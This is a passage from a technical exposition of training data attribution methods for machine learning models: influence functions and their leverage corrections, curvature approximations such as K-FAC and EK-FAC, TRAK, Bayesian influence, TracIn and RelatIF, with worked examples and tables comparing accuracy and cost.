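In least squares without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, which is 1 in the three-point example. The average leverage is therefore the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 100 parameters and 100,000 examples, the average is 0.001 and the correction is usually negligible. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 0.5 and a typical influence estimate is only half the true change in the parameters.

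*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the correction to data attribution. A rescaled influence function is the Newton-step estimate for a single example, and the estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates. In logistic regression, this multiplies each ordinary estimate by 1/(1 − h), which adds almost nothing to the running time.

They compared both kinds of estimate with retraining on five two-class tasks covering images, sound and spam. For each task, they trained a logistic regression, with a mild penalty on large coefficients, on fixed numerical features of the data. The models had many parameters relative to the amount of data, from 2,048 parameters for 9,600 images of cats and dogs to the same number for 1,800 images of dogs and fish. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time, some chosen at random and others for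 their similarity or for properties such as high loss. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the resulting changes in predictions and losses. Rescaled estimates were close to the true values in nearly every case, with some visible errors on the sound data.

Two further experiments connect the underestimation to the number of parameters. On film reviews represented by 512 features, the ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed when there were many more reviews than features. As Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the number of reviews, the ordinary estimates got worse while the rescaled ones remained accurate. On the dog and fish images, they varied the strength of the penalty and found that ordinary influence functions were accurate only when it was strong. A strong penalty keeps leverages low because it adds curvature that remains when examples are removed.

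They also added a test image with the wrong label to a training set of cars and trucks, and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that image. Across different images, ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect, while rescaled estimates were much closer. Someone searching for corrupted data could overlook such an example because its score is too low.

Influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing a group of training points but still rank groups in nearly the right order. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of up to 25% of the data from logistic regressions on five datasets. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the estimates were often far too small. Koh and colleagues split the error into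 the difference between retraining and a Newton step and the difference between that step and the influence function. The Newton step was accurate on most of the data they tested, so most of the error came from using the Hessian computed before the removal. They could not explain why the rankings stayed accurate, and they constructed counterexamples in which the rankings can be wrong.

The leverage factor may explain this. If it is similar for all examples, the estimates are all too small by about the same proportion and their order doesn't change. In the cat and dog task the factors evidently differed, because ordinary influence functions got even the order of the removed groups wrong. The size of the underestimate depended on how the examples had been selected.

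Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how the errors scale for a logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, n examples and d parameters, where d is much smaller than √n. When one random example is removed, the Newton step has an average error of order d/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The influence function has an average error of order d^(3/2)/n², which is larger by a factor of √d. The parameters change by an amount of order √d/n, so the relative error of the influence function is about d/n, which is also the average leverage.

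When many randomly chosen examples are removed at once, adding up their corrected individual effects underestimates the combined effect, because the removals together also reduce the total curvature. For k removals, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the sum by another factor of n/(n − k). In experiments on synthetic data and film reviews, this was substantially more accurate than correcting only the individual effects, especially when many examples were removed.

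The leverage factor cannot correct the influence estimates for a model that fits every target exactly. All the residuals are then zero, so under squared error the gradients and influence estimates are zero too, although removing an example may still change the model. In linear regression, each leverage is then 1, and the corrected formula becomes zero divided by zero. A penalty on the coefficients avoids this by keeping the residuals nonzero and the leverages below 1. Rescaled influence functions still require the inverse Hessian, and the experiments supporting them so far use logistic regression.

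### Koh and Liang's comparison with retraining

The main early evidence that influence functions could work in machine learning came from two comparisons on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In the first, Koh and Liang chose a test image that the logistic regression mentioned earlier had misclassified. They estimated the influence of every training image on the loss for that test image, selected the 500 with the largest absolute estimates, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely.

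This model came close to meeting the assumptions. Its loss was convex, partly because of a penalty on large parameters, and the optimizer was suited to finding the exact minimum. The model had seven training images per parameter, which helped keep the leverages low, and the penalty reduced them further.

The second comparison used a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, with 2,616 parameters. Koh and Liang used a tenth of the training images to make repeated retraining feasible. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000, each using the full training set, reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upwards in every direction, so they added a damping constant of 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimates, the Pearson correlation between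 estimated and actual changes was 0.86. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line of any slope, so it would be the same if all the estimates were too small by the same factor.

After deleting each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps instead of retraining the network from scratch. This keeps the new model near the old one, where the quadratic approximation is most likely to hold. Both comparisons selected images by the size of the estimate, so they could detect scores that were too high, but an image whose effect the formula badly underestimated, like point C, might never have been selected for retraining. Bae and colleagues later found that the estimates agreed well with retraining for logistic regression but poorly for neural networks with several layers.

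Influence functions can nevertheless find the examples behind an error without measuring their effects accurately. In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would return to hospital. The data had included 24 children under ten, but they removed 20 who had not returned. Three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these test children, each of the four training children had an estimated influence 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients gave little indication of the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child.

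## Approximating curvature in large models

Computing an influence function requires the inverse of the Hessian. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its number of rows, so inverting this one would take about 10²⁷ operations, or some 30,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

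The formula uses only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter, so the full inverse does not have to be computed. Researchers solve for this product iteratively, replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to invert, reduce the gradients to fewer dimensions first, or avoid inversion by sampling.

### Iterative solvers

Software can multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without storing H. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v, so software can compute it by differentiating the gradient along v. This takes at least as much computation as the gradient itself, but its memory use grows with the number of parameters, while storing H would take memory that grows with the square of that number.

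An iterative solver uses products of H with vectors to search for the vector x that satisfies Hx = v. Conjugate gradient, the standard choice for large systems with positive curvature, computes the remaining error v − Hx at each step and picks a new search direction that does not undo earlier progress. Each step needs an exact product, which requires a pass through all the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason conjugate gradient is uncommon in influence calculations for neural networks.

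Koh and Liang found it more efficient to use LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which estimates each product from a small batch of examples. It starts with r = v and repeats the update

new r = v + r − αHr

where α is a small positive constant. Once r stops changing, αHr = v, so αr is the answer.

The number of steps needed depends on the curvature. With α = 1, the starting value is already correct in a direction with a curvature of 1. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the answer should be 100 times the starting value, but r reaches only 64 times that value after 100 steps and needs about 460 steps to come within 1%. Stopping early understates the effect of examples that act through flat directions. A larger α would help in these directions, but the updates can diverge in steep ones. The small batches also add random error. Grosse and colleagues report that accurate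 results often take thousands of steps, and the whole calculation has to run again for each query.

### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

To cope with flat directions, damping replaces H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. In a direction with curvature h, the calculation then divides by h + λ instead of h. With λ = 0.01, this makes little difference where the curvature is 1, but where the curvature is 0.0001, the calculation multiplies the gradient by about 99 instead of 10,000. Damping also makes LiSSA converge faster, because it raises the curvature of the flattest directions.

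λ affects the ranking of examples. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, the calculation divides by nearly the same number in every direction, and the ranking becomes that of a plain gradient dot product.

A small λ does not solve the problem of negative curvature. With h = −0.02 and λ = 0.01, the calculation divides by −0.01, which multiplies the gradient by 100 and reverses its sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this by treating the network's outputs as linear functions of its parameters:

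G = average over the training examples of JᵀCJ

Here J contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and C contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the usual losses, C has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, and G + λI is invertible for any λ > 0.

G omits the curvature of the model's outputs multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs. Suppose a model with one parameter outputs θ², its target is 4, and the loss is half the squared error. At θ = 1, the Hessian is 4 − 6 = −2, while the Gauss-Newton value is 4. At θ = 2, the model fits the target perfectly and both values are 16. The approximation is therefore best when training errors are small and can be poor early in training.

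### Kronecker-factored curvature

The Gauss-Newton matrix is still as large as the Hessian. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which Martens and Grosse developed in 2015 to speed up training, approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix using factors small enough to invert.

K-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights. If M is 1,000 and P is 4,000, the layer has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

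To shrink the block, K-FAC uses the structure of the gradient. The gradient for the weight between an input and an output is the value of the input times the gradient of the loss at the output. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients vary independently of each other across the data. It then needs only two matrices: A, the average products of pairs of inputs, and S, the average products of pairs of output gradients. In the example they have 1 million and 16 million entries. The approximate block is their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two separate inverses. If V is the layer's share of the query gradient, written as a table with P rows and M columns, the required product is

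S⁻¹VA⁻¹

Inverting A and S takes roughly a billionth of the work of inverting the full block. The inversion happens once per model, and each query then needs only matrix multiplications.

K-FAC's curvature estimate can be wrong because it assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent. Suppose a weight's input and the gradient at its output are both 2 for one example and both 0 for another. The weight's gradients are then 4 and 0, so the average squared gradient is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, also 2, and gets 4.

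EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) corrects this kind of error. It computes the eigenvectors of A and S, which together define M × P directions in the space of the layer's weights, and then measures the average squared gradient along each direction. In the example with a single weight, it would give the correct value of 8. Damping adds λ to each measured value. The directions still come from K-FAC, so EK-FAC cannot represent interactions between them. It also takes more memory. The example layer needs 21 million stored numbers, more than five times its number of weights.

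Both methods compute these averages with labels sampled from the model's predictions. For language models, this gives the Gauss-Newton matrix. Using the actual training labels gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which Grosse and colleagues say has less favourable properties.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest models in earlier influence-function work were image models with 300 million. They computed the scores from only the weights of the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. They treated the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, as fixed, so the scores miss any influence through changes to the attention weights. For the largest models, they also divided each layer's matrix into smaller blocks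 to save memory.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA, although EK-FAC computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product orders of magnitude faster. The paper measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than retraining. The PBRF is the change in a trained model when one example's weight changes while the model's parameters and its predictions on other examples stay close to their original values. The result therefore supports using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but it doesn't show that either method predicts the effect of removing data.

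Once the inverse took little compute, most of the remaining compute went to the gradients of the training texts. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. They tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter can miss texts that are related in meaning but share few words with it. Alternatively, they computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries. To fit hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed the gradient for each weight matrix into a sum of 32 outer products of vectors, which hardly changed the scores. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus and probably missed some sequences more influential than those they found.

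### Random projection in TRAK and TrackStar

Random projection reduces the number of entries in each gradient before any curvature calculation. It multiplies a gradient with d entries by a random matrix to produce k numbers, each a random weighted sum of all d entries. If k is large enough, the dot products between gradients stay nearly the same with high probability. The curvature matrix is then k by k instead of d by d. With k = 1,000, it has a million entries, and a laptop can invert it.

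TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Linearise the model. TRAK treats the output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. For a classifier, the output is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. Training then resembles a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients.
2. Project each gradient down to a vector φ of k numbers.
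3. Solve for the scores with a simplified form of the approximate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Average over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data.

The simplified formula for one model is

score of z on q = φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) × (1 − p(z))

where Φ is a table with one row of projected gradients for each training example. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Gauss-Newton matrix. The last factor gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly. Besides the leverage denominator, the formula omits the weights p(1 − p) that logistic regression would place inside ΦᵀΦ, so examples with confident predictions contribute as much curvature as uncertain ones.

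In the fourth step, TRAK averages the factor 1 − p and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages. This reduces the effect of differences between seeds, which are not due to the data. Finally, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those with the smallest magnitudes to zero. It uses the amount that gives the highest LDS on a set of trained models, so the final scores are partly tuned to the measure Park and colleagues use to evaluate them.

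TRAK was tested on image classifiers and a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question. Its LDS was comparable to that of datamodels, and it used on average more than 100 times less computation. Training the models for the fourth step still takes a lot of computation for a large language model. Using several checkpoints from one training run instead takes less.

Tong and colleagues worked out how much error each step adds. They compared two extreme cases, a query identical to a training example and a query independent of all the training data. Removing an example has a true effect on the model's output that is about ‖β‖ times as large in the identical case, where ‖β‖ is the length of the true parameter vector. They expect ‖β‖ to be large in a large model.

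In both cases, the linearisation error is of the same order as the effect itself, so the sizes of the scores are unreliable and the exact ranking can change. But the error is small where the effects are small, so strongly influential examples remain separate from weak ones. The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller than the effect by a factor of about √n for n training examples.

Projecting from d dimensions to k can destroy the separation between strong and weak scores. It multiplies the score by about k/d when the query is identical to the example, but by about √(k/d) when the two are independent. If k is 1% of d, strong scores shrink a hundredfold and weak ones tenfold, so the ratio between them falls by a factor of ten. To preserve the separation, k must be much larger than d/‖β‖².

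Tong and colleagues measured the size of the problem in a simulation with a 200-parameter classifier. They divided the 5th percentile of the scores for identical pairs by the 95th percentile for independent pairs, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after applying both linearisation and the leave-one-out formula. It fell to 1.11 after projection to half the original number of dimensions, 0.89 after projection to a quarter, and 0.42 after projection to a tenth.

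The main theorems do not cover models with more parameters than training examples. Many of the neural networks people use TRAK on are in this group, but experiments on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. This pattern makes TRAK more suitable for finding a few strongly influential examples than for ranking a whole dataset.

TrackStar, a method by Chang and colleagues, adapts projection to the pretraining data of language models. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes its main components. TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by a measure of that entry's typical size, recorded by the Adam optimizer during training. It then projects the gradients for each part of the network separately and corrects for curvature with a mixture of empirical Fisher matrices. It can also scale the resulting vectors to a length of one. This stops texts with unusually large gradients from dominating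 the results, but it discards information about the size of the effect, so two texts whose gradients point the same way get the same score even if one gradient is ten times as long.

### Sampling instead of inverting

The Bayesian influence function needs no Hessian at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it, in which parameters with a lower training loss are more probable. If the loss on a training example and the loss on the query tend to rise and fall together across the cloud, the example is helpful. The estimate is

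removal effect of z on q ≈ Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

where Cov is the covariance over the cloud. This is an exact result for the rate at which the average query loss changes as the example loses weight. Like an ordinary influence function, it extrapolates from that rate to complete removal.

In the toy model with the examples 1, 2 and 6, ordinary influence functions give +2/3, +1/3 and −1 for query 2. If the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−total training loss), θ has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1/3. The covariances are then +0.72, +0.39 and −0.94. Each is 1/18 higher than the influence estimate because removing any example also widens the distribution of θ, which raises the average loss slightly. In general, the ordinary influence function is the leading term of the covariance, and the remaining terms reflect the shape of the loss beyond its curvature at one point.

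Kreer and colleagues sample parameters around the trained ones by starting from the trained parameters and taking many small steps. Each step combines a gradient from a batch of training data, a pull back towards the trained parameters and some random noise. At each recorded point, they compute the losses of all the training examples and queries of interest, then calculate the covariances of these losses at the end. The pull has the same role as damping, so its strength affects the scores, and there is no theory yet for choosing that strength.

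The method works for any differentiable network, including layers that EK-FAC cannot handle, and a single run can give a score for every pair of tokens. But it has to evaluate every training example at every recorded point, and its scores have sampling error. Even with 2,000 independent points, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, and successive points on the same path are not independent. Small differences between weakly related examples can therefore be noise.

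On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method's LDS matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, and both did better than TRAK and plain gradient similarity, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. In a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. For the largest Pythia models, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. But this comparison used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, too few to spread out the fixed time needed to fit EK-FAC, and checking either method's accuracy at that size would have required too much compute for retraining.

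### Does better curvature give better scores?

A more accurate Hessian does not necessarily give more accurate scores, because influence functions rest on other approximations too. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and measured the LDS with about 5,000 retrained models for each setting. To measure the error of an approximate inverse Hessian, they multiplied a gradient by it and then by the true Hessian, which would return the original gradient if the inverse were exact.

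Approximations with lower curvature error consistently had a higher LDS. The exact Hessian had the highest LDS or close to it, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the same matrix without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The next table shows how much each successive simplification contributed to the total decline in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

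| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Using EK-FAC within layers | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

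A simplification that causes little curvature error can still damage the scores most. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused little of the error but most of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, this replacement mattered much less, as expected when training errors are smaller. Ignoring interactions between layers then caused almost half of the drop in LDS but only 8% of the curvature error. The differences between the methods narrowed as training approached convergence and widened in deeper networks.

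These results come from one small dataset and simple networks without attention layers. Hong and colleagues also used no damping. They instead discarded directions with almost no curvature, and did not test how much the cut-off mattered. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a different approach. Its algorithm, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver similar to LiSSA. ASTRA needed fewer steps than the ordinary solver and was more accurate than EK-FAC alone, and the more accurate inverse Hessian-vector products significantly improved the influence scores.

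Correcting for curvature may still not be worth the computation in some applications. *Under the Influence* includes a version without this correction, which compares only the directions of projected gradients, and notes that there are reasons to think this is a better choice than it sounds.

### Software and its costs

Two recent open-source libraries, Bergson and dattri-LLM, implement these methods for large language models. Bergson can save projected gradients to disk, so later queries do not need another pass through the training data. It can also stream the training data and keep only the scores, which saves storage but requires the queries to be chosen in advance. Its developers, Quirke and colleagues, tested it on a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 400 retrained models and 50 queries. The LDS was 0.26 for EK-FAC with full gradients and 0.18 for TrackStar. They consider TrackStar's lower score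 consistent with its compression.

dattri-LLM saves memory by not always writing gradients out in full. The gradient of a layer is a sum, over the tokens in a text, of products between the layer's inputs and its output gradients. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs and a text of 128 tokens, storing these factors takes 640,000 numbers instead of 4 million and loses no information. Above 800 tokens, the full gradient is smaller. The library estimates which form is cheaper for each operation and uses that one. It can also project the inputs and output gradients separately, for example to 64 numbers each, which shrinks the curvature matrices as well.

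In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their library with Bergson on three language models. They trained each model on 512 passages of 128 tokens, then repeated the run 50 times, each time omitting a different passage and keeping everything else the same. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the scores and the measured effects of omitting passages, averaged over 64 queries, and the time to score all the queries on one B200 GPU.

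| Method and library | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, projected (dattri-LLM) | 0.70, 15 s | 0.42, 50 s | 0.30, 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full (dattri-LLM) | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 447 s | 0.40, 3,444 s |
| EK-FAC, full (Bergson) | 0.68, 171 s | 0.43, 4,560 s | did not fit |
| TrackStar (Bergson) | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 289 s | 0.37, 368 s |

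Projection did not reduce accuracy on GPT-2, but it lowered the correlation by a quarter on OLMo-3. Full EK-FAC on OLMo-3 took 27 times as long as the projected version and used 139 gigabytes of memory instead of 40. TrackStar beat projected EK-FAC on that model, so neither of these less demanding methods is better at every model size. These correlations are not comparable with the LDS values from Bergson's test, because they measure the effect of removing single passages from one fixed training run, while LDS involves training on random subsets.

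Liu and colleagues also measured speed on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs and passages of 512 tokens. With projection, dattri-LLM's EK-FAC processed 337 passages a second for a model with half a billion parameters and 5.6 for the largest model. Plain gradient dot products reached 6.9 on the largest model, so the curvature correction added about a quarter to the running time there. Without projection, EK-FAC in Bergson and in another library, Kronfluence, ran out of memory by the time models reached 14 billion parameters.

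At 5.6 passages a second, scoring a trillion tokens of training text for the largest model would take about 11 years on those four processors, or four days on 4,000. Saving the projected gradients would avoid repeating this work for later queries, but it would take about nine petabytes of storage, because each passage needs 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of the model's 560 scored layers.

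## Gradient dot products and TracIn

The simplest gradient-based score is the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. It requires no curvature matrix and estimates how much one training step on the example would lower the query loss.

### One step of gradient descent

A step of gradient descent on the example z changes the parameters to

θ′ = θ − η∇L(z, θ)

where η is the step size. For a small step, the query loss changes by roughly the query's gradient times the change in the parameters, so

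L(q, θ) − L(q, θ′) ≈ η × ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ)

A positive dot product means that the step lowers the query loss, so the score counts the example as helpful.

In the toy model with examples 1, 2 and 6, the gradients at θ = 3 are 2, 1 and −3, and the gradient for query 2 is 1. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that a step on example 1 lowers the query loss by 0.2. The step moves θ to 2.8 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. For example 6, the formula predicts a rise of 0.3, and the true rise is 0.345. The errors come from the curvature of the query loss and shrink with the square of the step size.

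The dot product stays the same if the example and the query are swapped, but the true effects differ slightly. A step on 1 lowers the loss on 2 by 0.18, while a step on 2 lowers the loss on 1 by 0.195. *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, by Tai, Zhang and colleagues, therefore represents the effects of training examples on one another as a graph with a separate weight for each direction.

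Isonuma and Titov derive both the dot product and the influence function from a single step of unlearning, which moves the parameters to raise the loss on the training example. The predicted rise in query loss is the dot product if the step follows the gradient, and the influence function if it is a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature.

### How curvature changes the ranking

In the toy model the curvature is 1, so the two scores agree up to scale. They can disagree when the curvature differs between directions. Suppose it is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example P has the gradient (10, 0) and example Q has (0, 1). The dot product is 10 for P and 1 for Q. The influence function first divides each entry of the example's gradient by the curvature in that direction. Ignoring the factor 1/n, this gives 10/100 = 0.1 for P and 1/1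 = 1 for Q.

P's gradient is ten times as large as Q's, but it lies in a direction where the loss on the rest of the training data has a hundred times the curvature. Removing P therefore moves the minimum only a tenth as far as removing Q does. The dot product misses this difference because it depends on the gradients and not on the curvature.

Damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature, moves the influence function from one ranking to the other:

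| Damping λ | P: 10/(100 + λ) | Q: 1/(1 + λ) | P's score divided by Q's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0909 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0099 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.00099 | 0.0001 | 9.9 |

At λ = 10 the two examples have equal scores, and at larger λ P scores higher. As λ grows, both scores shrink towards zero, but when multiplied by λ they approach 10 and 1, the two dot products. The dot product is therefore the limit of the influence function under heavy damping, up to scale. A researcher who finds that the two methods rank data alike should check the damping before concluding that curvature is unimportant.

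### Ideal TracIn

A dot product at the end of training describes a step that the model never took. TracIn, whose name is short for tracing gradient descent, adds up the effects of the steps it did take. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal case in which each training step uses one example. That example gets credit for the whole change in query loss during the step:

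ideal TracIn score of z on q = sum of [L(q, θₜ) − L(q, θₜ₊₁)] over all steps t that used z

Each training step uses exactly one example, so, unlike removal effects, the scores of all the examples add up to the total drop in query loss over training.

The ideal score also depends on when the run used an example. Suppose the toy model starts at θ = 0 and trains with a step size of 0.5 on two identical copies of the number 4, and the query is also 4. The first copy moves θ from 0 to 2 and lowers the query loss from 8 to 2, so its score is 6. The second moves θ from 2 to 3 and lowers the loss from 2 to 0.5, so its score is 1.5. Reversing the order would swap the scores. But if either copy were missing, training would end at θ = 2 with a loss of 2 instead of 0.5, so each has a removal effect of 1.5. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of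 magnitude, although averaging over random orderings of the data would make them equal.

Real training processes examples in batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among the members of a batch. The one-step approximation solves this problem. A batch of b examples moves the parameters by the average of their gradients, so the predicted drop in query loss is a sum with one term per example:

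TracIn score of z on q = sum of (η/b) × ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ∇L(z, θₜ) over all steps t whose batch contained z

Garima and colleagues tested the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 random test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The test supports the estimates for whole batches, but it cannot show whether the formula correctly divides a change among the examples in a batch.

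### The checkpoint version

Computing these scores exactly requires either choosing the queries before training or saving the parameters at every step. For a model with 100 million parameters, saving 100,000 steps at four bytes per parameter would take 40 terabytes. The practical version of TracIn uses only k saved checkpoints:

checkpoint TracIn score of z on q = η₁∇L(q, θ₁)ᵀ∇L(z, θ₁) + … + ηₖ∇L(q, θₖ)ᵀ∇L(z, θₖ)

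Here θ₁ to θₖ are the parameters at the checkpoints, and η₁ to ηₖ are the step sizes that training used just before them. Five checkpoints of the same model take two gigabytes. Scoring n examples requires n × k training gradients, plus k gradients for each query, so using five checkpoints takes about as much work as five more passes through the data.

When a layer's gradient is the product of an input vector and an output gradient, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the two inputs times the dot product of the two output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this takes about 5,000 multiplications instead of 4 million. It also shows that a training example gets a large score for a query when the layer receives similar inputs for both and the model makes similar errors on both. Garima and colleagues used this shortcut and random projection to apply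 TracIn to the last layer of an image classifier trained on 1.28 million images, using three checkpoints.

The checkpoint formula scores every example at every checkpoint, whichever batch the example was in. Identical copies have identical gradients at the same parameters, so they always get equal scores. In the example with two copies of the number 4, a single checkpoint at the end of training gives each copy 0.5 × (−1) × (−1) = 0.5. These scores add up to 1, less than the 7.5 drop in query loss, because most of the learning happened before the checkpoint.

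The formula assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints. A language model trained on each text only once in the whole run does not fit this assumption, because the formula counts the text at all k checkpoints. Garima and colleagues also interpret the score as an estimate of the effect an example would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. This interpretation allows scores for examples outside the training set, which had no effect on the model.

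Both versions also assume plain gradient descent. Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each gradient into later steps, or rescale each parameter's gradient, as Adam does. An example's gradient is then not the direction in which the example moved the parameters. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that adding momentum to TracIn would make it much less simple.

### Why outliers lead the rankings

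The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. An example can therefore score high because its gradient points the same way as the query's or because its gradient is very long.

In logistic regression, the gradient's length is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the recorded label. If the model gives a correctly labelled image's label a probability of 99%, this factor is 0.01. If it gives a mislabelled image's recorded label a probability of only 1%, the factor is 0.99, so with inputs of similar size the mislabelled image has a gradient 99 times as long. It can then outscore a correctly labelled image whose cosine with the query is 0.9, even if its own cosine is only 0.01. Such an example can reach the top of the rankings for many unrelated queries, as helpful for some and harmful for others. Hammoudeh and Lowd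 call the opposite problem a "low-loss penalty", where examples that the model predicts confidently appear to have little influence, even if the model learned a great deal from them earlier.

Garima and colleagues ran into this problem while studying a classifier of Wikipedia articles, and removed misclassified examples from the lists to see a clearer pattern. For an article on Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, the most harmful remaining examples were articles on a Polish poet, a boy-band singer and an Irish musician, all labelled as artists. All three articles mention politics, because the poet and the singer were also politicians and the musician is a politician's son.

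Long gradients help find wrong labels. An example's self-influence under the dot product is the squared length of its gradient, so ranking by self-influence is the same as ranking by gradient length. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by self-influence under checkpoint TracIn, using only the last layer. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions.

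Influence functions divide by curvature, but they still select outliers. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (*RelatIF*, 2020) used them to find the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test digits. Only 2,704 different images appeared, and the model assigned their recorded labels an average probability of 0.168.

### Normalisation and RelatIF

Normalisation divides a score by some measure of the example's size. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients leaves their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. RelatIF, short for relative influence, applies the same idea to influence functions. Barshan and colleagues asked which example has the largest effect on the query when its weight may change only enough to cause a fixed overall change in the model. They measured that overall change in two ways, which lead to two formulas:

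θ-RelatIF = influence score / length of H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

ℓ-RelatIF = influence score / √(self-influence of z)

The first limits how far the parameters move. It ranks examples by the cosine between the query's gradient and the change in the parameters. The second limits the average squared change in the model's losses, so it treats a parameter shift as large only if it changes the predictions. The choice of normalisation affects the ranking of P and Q:

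| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.1 | 1 |
| θ-RelatIF | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.1 | 1 |

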